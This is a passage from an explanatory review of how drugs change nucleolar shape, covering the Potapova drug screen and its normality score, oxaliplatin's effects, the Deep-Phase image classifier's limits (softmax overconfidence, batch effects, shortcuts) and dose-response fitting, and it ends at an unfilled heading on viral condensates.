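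Potapova and colleagues disagree, arguing that CDK9 acts on the nucleolus directly. When they gave RPE1 cells α-amanitin for five hours, the nucleoli barely changed, whereas flavopiridol and three more-selective CDK9 inhibitors broke them up. In cells treated with CDK inhibitors, 148 proteins carried fewer phosphate groups. Of these, 27 were nucleolar, including Treacle, which helps bring Pol I to the ribosomal genes. Purified CDK9 added phosphate to Treacle in a test tube. In cells, Treacle normally bound Pol I, but it detached when the team blocked CDK9.

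This evidence makes a direct effect plausible but does not prove it. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* asked the team to mutate the phosphate sites on Treacle and see whether the nucleolus came apart. The team did not do the experiment, replying that Treacle was unlikely to be the only target. The α-amanitin result is also open to doubt, because total new RNA fell by only about 10%, so the poison may not have blocked Pol II completely. Both mechanisms could well operate together.

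Researchers also disagree about whether Pol I keeps working. Quinodoz and colleagues found it still active after an hour of flavopiridol, and Burger's group measured a moderate drop in rRNA transcription after inhibiting CDK9. Potapova's group treated cells for ten hours before starting to label new RNA, and found that RNA production had fallen by more than 80%. In images taken after five hours, about 70% of the Pol I had left the ribosomal genes. The simplest reading is that processing fails early and transcription declines later. Burger and colleagues suggest that the processing failure itself slows Pol I.

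Flavopiridol also changed nucleolar shape more than DRB usually does. Within two to three hours, UBF spread into dotted strings and nearly all the nucleolin dispersed. Potapova and colleagues called this a "bare scaffold", and it looks like an extreme necklace. Some nucleophosmin gathered in small round droplets that touched but never merged. The nucleoli formed again within four to six hours after the team washed out the drug, so the cells were not dying.

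The changed shape may in turn make rRNA processing worse. In *Nucleolar disruption leads to the spatial separation of key 18S rRNA processing*, both actinomycin D and DRB moved most of the U3 particles away from other parts of the machinery that makes 18S rRNA, so a cell may still have all the parts it needs but not in one place.

Descriptions of the necklace vary more than those of the cap. Ghosh and colleagues use "necklace" for broken beads of GC and saw little change in UBF after an hour of DRB. *RAD54L coordinates the nucleolar DNA damage response to maintain rDNA stability* reports caps after four hours of DRB in a cancer cell line. Dose, cell type and timing may explain these differences, but anyone who labels training images still has to decide how to distinguish one shape from another.

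### A screen of 1,180 cancer drugs

Most earlier studies looked at a few drugs at a time. Potapova and colleagues tested 1,180 anticancer compounds, each at 1 and 10 micromolar for 24 hours. They chose RPE1 cells to learn how the drugs affect healthy nucleoli, which could help explain side effects. They then stained the cells for UBF and nucleolin and photographed hundreds of cells for each compound.

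A compound counted as a hit if its average "nucleolar normality score" differed from that of untreated cells by more than two standard deviations. There were 152 hits (12.9% of compounds), 83 at both doses and 69 only at the higher one. All of them lowered the score. When the team tested the hits again, the new scores correlated well with the old ones (r = 0.8).

Most hits also reduced the number of cells. But many drugs in the library killed cells or stopped their growth without disturbing the nucleolus, so a low score indicates more than poor cell health.

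Potapova and colleagues sorted the disturbed nucleoli into four kinds:

| Kind of stress | Typical drugs | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Pol I inhibitors and drugs that wedge into DNA | Small, round nucleoli with caps |
| Metabolic | Inhibitors of mTOR and PI3K, two kinases that promote growth | Smaller nucleoli with much the same layout |
| Protein damage | Inhibitors of HSP90, which helps proteins fold, or of the proteasome, which breaks them down | Slightly condensed UBF, sometimes with clumps of faulty protein |
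| Bare scaffold | Inhibitors of CDK9 and related kinases | Strands of ribosomal DNA with UBF; GC dispersed |

Drugs with the same target often produced similar shapes, so an image may help show how a drug acts. For drugs that work in different ways, though, the size of the change in shape is a poor guide to the drop in RNA production. An mTOR inhibitor and a PI3K inhibitor cut RNA production by about 60% without rearranging the nucleolus much. The HSP90 inhibitor 17-AAG cut it by only about 40%, but made UBF condense into structures resembling mild caps.

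To check that the results were not limited to RPE1 cells, the team tested 12 of the stronger hits in two fibroblast lines and two colon cancer lines. All 12 lowered the score in every line, though by different amounts. The cancer cells had lower scores before treatment, so the team compared each line only with its own untreated cells. A fixed cutoff taken from one cell type could easily mislabel cells of another type.

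### The normality score and what it misses

The score compares how strongly two proteins concentrate in the nucleolus:

Normality score = (nucleolin in nucleolus ÷ nucleolin in nucleoplasm) / (UBF in nucleolus ÷ UBF in nucleoplasm)

A computer program uses a DNA stain to outline each nucleus and the UBF signal to outline each nucleolus, then adds up the brightness of UBF and nucleolin inside and outside the nucleolar outline. When caps form, nucleolin leaks out and its inside-to-outside ratio falls, while UBF condenses and its ratio rises. Both changes lower the score. The Pol I inhibitor BMH-21, included in the library as a control, lowered it 7.7-fold.

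The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. Each pair gives the percentage of a protein inside and outside the nucleolus.

| Nucleolus | Nucleolin, in/out | Ratio | UBF, in/out | Ratio | Score | Relative to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60/40 | 1.50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.500 | 100% |
| Caps | 36/64 | 0.56 | 60/40 | 1.50 | 0.375 | 25% |
| Necklace | 20/80 | 0.25 | 40/60 | 0.67 | 0.375 | 25% |
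| Both proteins leak | 50/50 | 1.00 | 40/60 | 0.67 | 1.500 | 100% |

The cap and the necklace get the same score although they look nothing alike and have different causes. In the last row, both proteins have leaked out of the nucleolus in proportion, so the score is still normal. Keeping the two ratios separate, instead of dividing one by the other, would distinguish all four cases.

The formula has other limitations. Both ratios use the same outlines, so the area of the nucleolus cancels out, and a nucleolus that shrank while keeping the same concentrations would score as normal. The score also includes no marker for the DFC. The program finds the nucleolus by its UBF, so when caps form, the outline follows them. The program may then count nucleolin that remains in the old body of the nucleolus as nucleoplasm, which would make the nucleolin seem more dispersed than it is.

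The score still suited the screen, which was meant to find disturbed nucleoli of any kind. The team went back to the images to tell the kinds apart. Across a small panel of drugs, the score correlated only weakly with RNA production, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = 0.33, p = 0.23). The panel was too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the score is no substitute for measuring RNA.

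### Oxaliplatin

In the simplest account of how a cap forms, a drug blocks transcription and the nucleolus then changes shape. Oxaliplatin, a platinum drug for colorectal cancer, may reverse that order. Researchers long assumed that oxaliplatin, like its relative cisplatin, kills cells mainly by damaging DNA, but later work suggested that it interferes with ribosome production.

In *Oxaliplatin disrupts nucleolar function through biophysical disintegration*, Schmidt, Jaafar and colleagues (2022) tagged the cell's own fibrillarin and nucleophosmin in colon cancer and bone cancer cells. After four hours in 10 micromolar oxaliplatin, close to the level in patients, fibrillarin had left the GC and formed many small spots throughout the nucleus, most of which no longer touched the GC. Cisplatin disturbed nucleoli only at ten times that dose, and actinomycin D produced caps but scattered fibrillarin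 less widely.

The same dose of oxaliplatin also cut precursor rRNA more than tenfold in four hours. An image taken at four hours could not show which change came first, so Schmidt and colleagues tracked both changes over time. The amount of new RNA per unit of nucleolar area stayed about normal for the first two hours, even though the nucleoli were already changing shape, and dropped between two and four hours. With actinomycin D, precursor rRNA fell before the nucleoli changed shape.

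The team concluded that oxaliplatin inhibits transcription indirectly, by pulling the layers apart, and that the resulting loss of rRNA disrupts the layers further. The evidence for this order is fairly good but incomplete, because the nucleoli had also shrunk, so their total output was already lower while the output per unit of area looked normal. Actinomycin D may also simply act faster than oxaliplatin. Schmidt and colleagues reply that the delay persisted at 100 micromolar, which makes a direct block of Pol I unlikely.

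Oxaliplatin may act on the protein fibrillarin in the nucleolus, but the team did not identify the drug's direct targets in living cells. In a test tube, oxaliplatin attached to fibrillarin, and the altered protein stayed dissolved at up to ten times the concentration at which normal fibrillarin forms droplets. That experiment used 100 micromolar oxaliplatin for 16 hours, a much harsher treatment than the cells received. A stronger hint is that cells making extra fibrillarin needed more than 15 times as much oxaliplatin to reach half the maximum toxic effect. Extra nucleophosmin gave no such protection, and extra fibrillarin did not protect against cisplatin.

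If Schmidt and colleagues are right, a disturbed nucleolus can cause low rRNA production as well as result from it. A drug that lowers rRNA production by disturbing the nucleolus would be easy to mistake for a Pol I inhibitor in a test that measured only RNA. The scattered fibrillarin would distinguish it in an image, provided that fibrillarin was stained.

### Other measures designed by hand

Many researchers just check whether nucleophosmin has left the nucleolus. This sign is easy to see and very sensitive, but almost any harsh treatment can produce it. Yang and colleagues list heat, lack of oxygen, ultraviolet light, hydrogen peroxide, starvation and a range of drugs as causes. The test is therefore better for detecting a disturbance than for identifying its cause.

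Schmidt and colleagues measured each protein's preference for the nucleolus as an energy. If c(in) and c(out) are its concentrations inside and outside, the energy of moving it in is:

ΔG = −RT · ln(c(in)/c(out))

Here R is the gas constant and T the temperature. A more negative value means a stronger preference for the nucleolus. Oxaliplatin raised the value for fibrillarin and lowered it for nucleophosmin, while cisplatin lowered it for both. The normality score is built from similar ratios, but plotting one protein's energy against the other's shows the difference between their responses, which a single quotient can hide.

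Shape is harder to reduce to a formula. Schmidt's group used area and eccentricity, a measure of how far an outline departs from a circle. They also estimated surface tension from how much the edge of the nucleolus wobbled. Oxaliplatin, actinomycin D and a high dose of cisplatin all raised the tension about tenfold, so it could not separate the drugs. Ghosh and colleagues used the distance from each FC to the edge, which becomes negative once the FC has moved outside. This measure suits caps very well but would be less informative for a necklace, which may have no clear edge to measure from.

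Other groups sorted nucleoli into categories. In *High-Content Imaging Approaches to Quantitate Stress-Induced Changes in Nucleolar Morphology*, He, Soo and colleagues stained nucleolin and fibrillarin to separate normal nucleoli from those that had formed rings or dispersed. They used commercial software that includes some machine learning. A patent application, *Nucleolar structure evaluation and manipulation* (2017), describes a program that distinguishes normal nucleoli from altered ones. It also describes the effects of depleting each of the 80 human ribosomal proteins.

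Some disturbances may change the nucleolus too little for any of these methods to detect. Holmberg Olausson and colleagues note that nucleoli often stay intact when a cell loses a ribosomal protein, because transcription usually continues. Similarly, Yang and colleagues report that cancer drugs break up the nucleolus and release nucleophosmin if they block transcription or early processing, but not if they block only the late steps.

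## How Deep-Phase classifies microscope images

Hand-designed measures, such as normality scores and edge distances, require someone to decide in advance which feature of a nucleolus matters. Deep-Phase instead learns from examples which patterns separate one shape from another. According to the abstract of *Deep Learning of Functional Perturbations from Condensate Morphology*, the network classifies changes in a condensate's form directly from microscope images.

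This account is based on Princeton University's June 11, 2026, release, the abstract, and Đonlić's 2024 summary. None of them gives the network's architecture or accuracy.

### From treated cells to scored images

The researchers treat living cells with drugs that block known steps of ribosome production, and an automated microscope photographs the fluorescent nucleoli. Đonlić used images of this kind as the training set. Princeton University reports hundreds of human cells imaged under a range of drug conditions, and tens of thousands of training images. These images fall into three classes: normal nucleoli, caps and necklaces.

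Each training image needs a class label. The simplest method is to label cells by drug, so that every cell treated with a Pol I inhibitor counts as a cap, but this mislabels any cell that didn't respond. Sorting by eye avoids this problem but depends on the sorter's judgment, especially for necklaces.

An image classifier turns the brightness values of a picture into one score per class through a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, a program compares the scores with the picture's assigned class and adjusts the multipliers slightly to raise that class's score. After many rounds, the network can score pictures that were not in the training set. Researchers don't have to specify which features to measure, such as roundness or the number of bright spots.

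After training their network, the Princeton researchers used it to classify images of cells treated with a panel of drugs. How much the caps and necklaces changed depended on the drug's concentration, and the researchers used this relationship to draw dose-response curves. Two anticancer drugs produced caps, an effect nobody had reported for them, and topotecan produced the flower, a shape outside the three classes.

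The two unexpected cap drugs are also mild evidence that the network learned more than the side effects of its training drugs. A network that had learned only those side effects would be unlikely to put cells treated with other drugs in the cap class.

Features learned from images are not necessarily better than features chosen by hand. In *MorphoHELM*, Hayir, Crawford and Lu (2026) compared several neural networks with CellProfiler, a program that measures a long list of features designed by people. They used images from Cell Painting, a method that stains many parts of the cell at once, and no network beat CellProfiler in every setting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to a tool like Deep-Phase, because Hayir and colleagues did not train the networks further for the task. Deep-Phase had the easier job of learning three shapes from many examples of each.

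### From scores to probabilities

The raw scores of a classifier can be any numbers, positive or negative. To make them comparable, most classifiers use a formula called softmax. For three classes with scores s₁, s₂ and s₃, the probability of class 1 is:

p₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃)

Here e is about 2.718. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the three probabilities add up to 1. The table applies the formula to four invented images.

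| Image | Scores (cap, normal, necklace) | Probabilities (cap, normal, necklace) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| B | 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 | 0.39, 0.32, 0.29 |
| C | −4, −9, −10 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 |
| D | 20, 18, 17 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |

Image A is clearly a cap. "Cap" is also the most probable class for image B, but only by a small margin. A program that reported only the top class would label image B a cap too. The full set of probabilities shows that none of the three classes is strongly favored, so the image may belong to none of them.

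A flat result can also have a mundane cause, such as a blurred picture. For a nucleolus partway between normal and capped, the model would more likely divide the probability between those two classes and give the necklace class a value near zero, so it helps to look at all three numbers.

A single cell's scores also mean something different from an average over many cells. If 39% of the cells in a dish have obvious caps, 32% look normal and 29% have obvious necklaces, the average scores will be almost the same as those for image B, even though the network classified each cell clearly. Anyone looking for new shapes therefore needs the scores of individual cells.

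### How a network can be confidently wrong

Images C and D show two weaknesses of softmax. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so C gets the same probabilities as A even though all of its scores are low. The three probabilities must add up to 1, and there is no fourth option for "none of these". D's scores are B's multiplied by ten. Scores can spread apart like this if a feature is much stronger in an unfamiliar image than in any training image, and a small lead for one class then becomes a high probability.

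Training also encourages confident classifications. Classifiers usually learn by reducing a penalty equal to −ln(p), where p is the probability they give to the correct class. The penalty is about 0.94 at a probability of 0.39 and about 0.01 at 0.99. It keeps shrinking as the scores move apart, even after the network has classified every training image correctly. Since every training image belongs to one of the three classes, the network is never rewarded for giving an unfamiliar shape similar probabilities for all three. If it recognizes caps by bright spots at the edge, it may classify any new shape with those spots as a cap.

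In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a network on handwritten digits and then gave it random noise. The network assigned the noise to some digit with an average probability of 91%.

Yet the top probability was useful for comparing images. In a random pair of one real digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network trained on ten kinds of objects was even better at separating familiar images from photographs of unfamiliar scenes. It gave the scenes an average top probability of 72%, but the familiar images ranked higher 95% of the time. A top probability is therefore meaningful only when compared with the values that familiar images usually get, and a value of 0.9 doesn't mean that the network is right 90% of the time.

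*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) offers a reason the method works as well as it does. In very simple models, confidence can be high far from the training data, as with image D. Deep networks trained on complex tasks filter an image for the features useful to the task, and an unfamiliar image tends to lower their confidence. Telling three nucleolar shapes apart is a simpler task than sorting photographs into a hundred kinds, so this drop in confidence may be smaller for Deep-Phase.

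### Detecting unfamiliar shapes under the microscope

Brangwynne said the network flagged the flower shape "as not fitting neatly into the other three categories." It could have done this by, for example, giving all three categories similar probabilities. A network trained on three categories has no output for a fourth, so researchers still had to look at the images and decide that the shape was new.

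Two recent studies suggest that the flower could easily have gone unnoticed. In *Deep generative classification of blood cell morphology*, Deltadahl, Gilbey and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary blood cells but left out blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukemia, then tested whether the models would mark blasts as abnormal. A standard classifier caught only 28% of them.

Their own model, CytoDiffusion, caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the normal cells. It adds random noise to an image, tries to predict that noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. To do this well, it must learn what cells of each class look like as a whole, whereas an ordinary classifier only has to learn the differences between classes. The method is slow, taking about 1.8 seconds per image, so 100,000 images would take about 50 hours on one processor.

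Even a detector this good raises many false alarms when the new shape is rare. If 10 of 1,000 cells had an unfamiliar shape, these rates would give about 9 correct flags and 38 false ones. Flags are more convincing when they come from many cells treated with the same drug, unless those cells also share a fault in the experiment.

In *PHOEBI*, Baranwal, Hasan and Vyas (2026) had less success with bacteria. They left each of six species out of the training set in turn and tested whether the model could detect it as new. Scores based on an image's overall resemblance to the known species did no better than chance. When left out, *Klebsiella aerogenes* even appeared more typical than the known species, because its features lay between those of the other five. A new nucleolar shape that combines traits of a cap and a necklace might go undetected for the same reason.

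Comparing each image with its nearest neighbors among the training images worked better. A left-out species may lie between the known ones overall but still have no training images close by. This method ranked an image containing the unfamiliar species as stranger than a familiar one about 70% of the time, which is a real improvement on chance, but it would miss too much to serve as the only check.

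The same study tested new mixtures of species the networks had been trained on. Networks with F1 scores, which account for both missed species and false detections, of 0.97 to 1.00 on familiar mixtures scored 0.44 to 0.61 on new ones. Marking all six species as present in every image would have scored 0.65. The networks had learned the combinations in the training set rather than the separate species. Something similar might happen with a nucleus that contains both a cap and a necklace, or with cells given two drugs at once, if the training images always showed one disturbance at a time.

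### Plates, microscopes and other batch effects

Researchers grow cells for a drug screen in plates with many small wells, often over several days. Images from different plates differ for reasons unrelated to the drugs. Biologists call these differences batch effects. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling* lists instrument calibration, reagent quality and a well's position on its plate among the causes.

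Changing the microscope has a larger effect. *Enhancing AI microscopy for foodborne bacterial classification using adversarial domain adaptation* compares images of small bacterial colonies taken in several ways. Phase-contrast images at 60× magnification showed fine distinctions between individual cells. Bright-field images had less contrast, and images at 20× lost much of the detail. The inner layers of a nucleolus are only a fraction of a micrometer across, so a loss of detail could remove the feature that the network relies on.

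Hayir and colleagues measured how much batch effects matter when a program matches drugs that work in the same way. Every method did best when it could compare images from the same batch, and worse when it couldn't. When the images came from different laboratories, no method did meaningfully better than chance. Matching repeats of the same drug was easier. On one set of images, even the weakest methods did about ten times better than chance in the hardest condition, where the drug sat in a different position on the plate.

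They also cite RxRx1, a collection of images of cells in which researchers had silenced one of about 1,100 genes. Early work reported more than 80% accuracy at identifying the gene, but a later version that tested networks on unfamiliar batches gave about 40%. Hayir and colleagues attribute the difference to networks that had learned to recognize the batches. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the later version also reduced the images from six color channels to three.

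Tong, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide a cleaner comparison in *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening*. On the three-channel images, an ordinary network identified 34.1% of the silenced genes in familiar batches and 28.7% in new ones. On the full six-channel images, it identified 70.3% in new batches. Losing half of the channels and changing the training set seem to have reduced accuracy more than the unfamiliar batches did.

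A fairly simple correction also helped a great deal. Inside the network, each feature x passes through a step that rescales it:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the feature's average over a group of images, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are numbers set during training. Normally, μ and σ also come from the training images. Recalculating them for each new batch raised accuracy on six-channel images from 70.3% to 86.0%.

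Suppose, for example, that brightness averages 100 on one plate, with a standard deviation of 20, and 150 on another, with a standard deviation of 30. A nucleolus with a brightness of 130 would be 1.5 standard deviations above average on the first plate and 0.67 below average on the second. Without the correction, the network would treat the two cases as the same.

The correction works when every batch contains a similar mix of treatments, as in RxRx1. If a plate held only cells treated with actinomycin D, nearly all of its nucleoli would have caps, and subtracting the plate's average would remove part of the drug's effect. In a nucleolar screen, researchers could avoid this by including untreated wells on every plate and comparing the treated cells with those.

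Other methods correct the features after a program has extracted them from the images. In *Evaluating batch correction methods for image-based cell profiling*, Arevalo, Su and colleagues (2024) tested ten such methods, which biologists had developed for single-cell measurements of gene activity. Harmony and Seurat RPCA stood out across conditions ranging from one laboratory over time to several laboratories with different microscopes. These methods make images easier to compare, but they cannot restore detail that a microscope did not record.

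### Shortcuts

Batch effects are most harmful when they correlate with the label a network is meant to predict. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) examines 104,904 images from the Human Protein Atlas, a public collection that shows where proteins are located in human cells. The images come from 1,457 plates, 99.25% of which contain a single cell line. A network could therefore identify the cell line from the plate's lighting or staining without learning anything about the cells.

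Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) defines it as reliance on easy features that work on the training data but generalize poorly to new data. The paper also notes that convolutional neural networks respond to image information that the unaided eye cannot detect, so inspecting the images by eye is not enough to rule out a shortcut.

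Deep-Phase would face this risk if all the caps came from one plate and all the necklaces from another. Spreading the drugs over many plates and keeping whole plates out of training would reduce the risk. The network could also learn to recognize necklaces partly by other changes in the nucleus, because flavopiridol affects much more than the nucleolus. Using several unrelated drugs for each class makes this less likely.

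Svatko, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for BioImaging*, used deliberately crude methods to test how much one can conclude from a good score. One method recorded only the average, spread and skew of the brightness in each color channel, ignoring pixel positions. Another used untrained neural networks with random settings. On a test of identifying genes with related functions, some untrained networks did about as well as trained ones, and the brightness figures alone recovered a substantial part of the signal.

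On a second test, which used eight drugs, however, trained networks did better overall. Untrained networks did about as well on some of the drugs, but others required training, probably because their effects are subtler. Two large networks trained on private collections of cell images also clearly beat the crude methods on the gene test. Svatko and colleagues recommend reporting crude methods alongside any new network, so readers can see how much training added.

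This comparison would be particularly informative for nucleoli. GC proteins disperse in both disturbed shapes, so a few brightness measurements might separate many of the images without any information about shape. These measurements reflect real biology, so a network could reasonably use them. But it would then work more like Potapova's normality score than like a shape classifier, and it might fail on a drug that rearranges the layers without dispersing them.

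### New cell lines and labels

According to the Princeton abstract, Deep-Phase adapts to "diverse cell lines, labels, and condensates". If the trained network works on new cells without retraining, it must have learned something general about caps and necklaces. The method is still useful if the team has to retrain it on new images each time, but the claim is weaker. Some retraining seems likely for the other condensates, which include nuclear speckles and droplets that respiratory syncytial virus forms in infected cells, because caps and necklaces are shapes of the nucleolus.

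Other tools vary in how easily they can be used on new kinds of images. *Machine learning models for segmentation and classification of cyanobacterial cells* presents one set of networks that outline cells and another, Cyclass, that sorts them by appearance. Its developers warn that the sorting networks, unlike the outlining ones, do not transfer easily to other imaging conditions or cell types, and that a new application will probably need a new network.

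A more favorable example is *DNAi*, a tool that measures fluorescent stretches of copied DNA. Its developers trained it on images from a Zeiss microscope and tested it on images from two other makes of microscope. It captured the relative differences between experiments, with small shifts compared with human counts. The tool includes an error-detection module, but some failures remained in the results. In the blood-cell study, with changes in microscope, camera and staining, the best conventional classifier was 73.8% accurate, compared with 85.4% for CytoDiffusion.

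A new cell line poses a different problem from a new microscope because the nucleoli themselves look different. Accuracy can vary widely even between cell lines that were all in the training set. In new batches, Tong and colleagues' ordinary network identified 78.9% of the silenced genes in HUVEC cells, from human blood vessels, but only 29.9% in U2OS cells, from a bone cancer. A single accuracy figure for all four cell lines would have hidden this gap. Recalculating the averages raised U2OS to 61.6%, so batch effects accounted for much of its poor result.

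A change of fluorescent label may be even harder for the network to handle. The same capped nucleolus appears as a few bright spots with a fibrillarin label and as a faded round body with a nucleophosmin label, so there is no reason to expect a network trained on the first pattern to recognize the second. The most demanding test would be to leave one cell line or label out of training, score its images with the unchanged network, and compare treated cells with untreated cells of the same line.

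## Measuring a drug's potency from shape

A dose-response curve shows how much of a drug a cell needs to produce an effect such as caps. It plots the size of the effect against the concentration of the drug. Pharmacologists usually summarize the curve by its IC50, the concentration that produces half of the maximum inhibition. A drug with an IC50 of 10 nanomolar is ten times as potent as one with an IC50 of 100 nanomolar. The Princeton group drew such curves from classified images and compared them with how strongly the same drugs inhibit RNA production.

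### From images to an IC50

To draw a curve, researchers treat separate wells of cells with increasing concentrations of one drug and photograph them after a fixed time. A classifier scores each nucleolus, and the researchers average the scores in each well. They then rescale the averages, because even untreated cells get a small cap score. If untreated wells average 0.05 and wells with a very high dose of actinomycin D average 0.85, a well that averages 0.45 is halfway between them, at 50% of the effect.

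The chapter *Assay Operations for SAR Support* in the Assay Guidance Manual, a standard handbook for drug testing, recommends rescaling against controls in this way. It also advises combining replicate wells from one run into a single point, preferably their median, because their errors are often correlated. By the same logic, cells in the same dish should not be counted as separate repeats of the experiment.

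The next step is to fit the Hill equation, also known as the four-parameter logistic model:

E(x) = E_min + (E_max − E_min) / (1 + (IC50/x)^n)

x is the concentration, E_min and E_max are the bottom and top of the curve, and n is the slope, or how abruptly the effect sets in. A program adjusts E_min, E_max, n and the IC50 until the curve fits the measured points as closely as possible. When x equals the IC50, the last term in the denominator is 1, so the effect is halfway between E_min and E_max regardless of the slope. The table shows an invented drug with an IC50 of 100 nanomolar and an effect that ranges from 0% to 100%.

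| Concentration (nM) | Effect with slope 1 | Effect with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 1% |
| 30 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 75% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Moving from 9% to 91% of the effect takes a hundredfold increase in concentration with a slope of 1, but only a tenfold increase with a slope of 2.

Some drugs never change every nucleolus, no matter how high the dose. If the curve levels off at 60%, the relative IC50 is the concentration that produces half that effect, or 30%. The manual recommends this measure for most tests. The absolute IC50 is the concentration at which the effect reaches 50%. For a drug with a slope of 1, a ceiling of 60% and a relative IC50 of 100 nanomolar, the absolute IC50 is 500 nanomolar. Researchers often report "the IC50" without saying which they mean, so two values for the same drug could differ fivefold just because the definitions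 differ.

The IC50 should also lie within the range of concentrations tested. Potapova and colleagues screened drugs at only two concentrations, 1 and 10 micromolar. The hypothetical drug above would have reached 91% and 99% of its effect at those doses. The screen would have detected it, but ordinary measurement noise would have made it indistinguishable from a drug ten times as potent.

Even a well-run test gives somewhat different results each time. In one example from the manual, the IC50 of a single compound ranged from 4.4 to 22.6 micromolar over 18 runs, and the manual calls this test stable. The manual summarizes such variation as the minimum significant ratio, which is roughly the smallest ratio between two potencies that counts as a real difference. This ratio was 4.4 in the example, and the manual accepts values up to 7.5. An IC50 from images may therefore differ severalfold from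 one from biochemistry and still be said to match it.

### Measuring RNA output separately

The potency for RNA production has to be measured without using shape. A common method is to give cells 5-ethynyluridine (5-EU), a modified building block that they put into new RNA. Researchers then preserve the cells and attach a fluorescent dye to the 5-EU. The dye's brightness shows how much RNA the cells made while 5-EU was present.

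5-EU marks all new RNA, not just rRNA. Potapova and colleagues use the total to estimate rRNA production because rRNA can make up about 80% of the RNA in a cell. But that figure includes old RNA, and rRNA lasts longer than most other kinds, so its share of new RNA is probably lower, closer to the 60% of transcription that Delfino and colleagues give. A drug that blocked only Pol II could therefore lower the signal without affecting the ribosomal genes.

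Measuring the total amount of rRNA understates a fall in production, because old rRNA remains. When Potapova's group blocked CDK9 and related kinases, new RNA fell by 70–80%, but staining with an antibody against rRNA fell by only 45–55%.

Drugs that block processing need a different test. Pol I may keep adding 5-EU to precursors that the cell can no longer cut, so total brightness can stay normal while the supply of finished rRNA falls. The brief labeling that Quinodoz and colleagues used can detect this because it shows how much of the new RNA remains uncut. Blocked processing leaves labeled precursors but few finished molecules, while blocked transcription leaves little labeled RNA of any kind. A curve based on caps is therefore best compared with a biochemical measurement of transcription, and a curve based on necklaces with one of processing.

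### How closely shape and RNA agree

The abstract of *Deep Learning of Functional Perturbations from Condensate Morphology* reports that changes in nucleolar structure were "tightly coupled" to the potencies of drugs that inhibit rRNA transcription and processing. A drug that inhibits RNA production at a low dose also tends to change the nucleolus at a low dose. This is the main evidence that Deep-Phase can measure the strength of a drug's effect as well as its type. But the abstract gives no individual IC50s, and "coupled" could mean that the two sets of values were equal or only that they rose and fell together.

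The difference matters because shape need not change in proportion to RNA. Suppose caps form only once rRNA production has fallen by 70%. If a drug halves production at 100 nanomolar and has a slope of 1, it reaches a 70% reduction at 233 nanomolar, which would be its IC50 for caps. A drug ten times as potent would have an IC50 of 10 nanomolar for rRNA production and 23.3 nanomolar for caps. The images would rank the two drugs correctly but make both look weaker than they are. A constant 2.3-fold shift would be hard to notice for one drug, given how much IC50s vary between runs, but it should show up across a large panel.

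A threshold would also make the curve for shape steeper than the curve for RNA. Nearly all nucleoli would change at once if every cell had the same threshold, but if thresholds varied, the average would rise gradually even though each nucleolus switched abruptly. Scores for individual cells can distinguish abrupt switching from a gradual change in every nucleolus, provided the classifier's probabilities do not exaggerate small differences.

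The Princeton group also found that shape depended on treatment time. At a low dose, the nucleolus may not lose enough rRNA to change shape within an hour but may do so within four, so the IC50 for shape can fall as treatment continues. A drug that enters cells slowly will look weak at first for the same reason. Even if shape followed RNA exactly, measuring RNA at one hour and shape at 24 hours could therefore give different potencies, so a fair comparison measures both in the same cells, or at least at the same times.

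The Princeton result can be reconciled with the weak, statistically insignificant correlation that Potapova and colleagues found between their normality score and new RNA, because the two groups asked different questions. Potapova's group compared drugs with different targets, each at one concentration, and chose most of them because they disturbed the nucleolus strongly. The Princeton group varied the dose of drugs known to block particular steps. As the dose of one drug rises, greater change in shape can accompany lower RNA output, even if the same change corresponds to different RNA losses for different drugs. One mTOR inhibitor, for example, removes more than half of new RNA with little rearrangement. A shape score probably measures RNA output best after calibration on drugs that act in the same way.

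### Nuclear speckles

According to Princeton University, the team saw similar dose responses in two other condensates, nuclear speckles and the factories of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), using drugs specific to each. The university does not name the drugs, but earlier studies show which kinds of drugs disturb these condensates.

Nuclear speckles lie in the spaces between chromosomes and concentrate proteins that process messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making proteins. Many of the proteins in speckles take part in splicing, which cuts unneeded stretches out of a new RNA and joins the remaining pieces. The review *Biomolecular condensates* describes two large proteins, SON and SRRM2, as the scaffold of the speckle. Kinases help control which splicing proteins stay in the speckle and which leave for active genes.

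Stopping transcription makes nuclear speckles swell and become round. *Revealing RCOR2 as a regulatory component of nuclear speckles* reports this effect in HeLa cells, a human cancer line, treated with actinomycin D. The usual explanation is that splicing proteins return to the speckles when genes stop supplying new RNA to splice. Actinomycin D is also the standard drug for producing nucleolar caps, so it changes two condensates in the same nucleus.

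Blocking splicing directly has much the same effect. *The Association of MEG3 lncRNA with Nuclear Speckles in Living Cells* notes that speckles round up when a drug inhibits splicing but not transcription. The study used pladienolide B to inhibit splicing, and the drug's effect on MEG3, the RNA being tracked, was reversible.

Drugs that block the CLK kinases, which add phosphate to splicing proteins, also enlarge speckles. In *Collective homeostasis of condensation-prone proteins via their mRNAs*, researchers treated HeLa cells with 1 micromolar of a CLK inhibitor. After eight hours, one splicing protein had moved strongly into the speckles, and by 16 hours the speckles were larger and fewer. Large speckles alone could therefore mean that a drug blocks transcription, splicing or CLK kinases. A trained network may find differences that these descriptions leave out, but it would need to be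 tested on all three types of drug.

### The factories of respiratory syncytial virus

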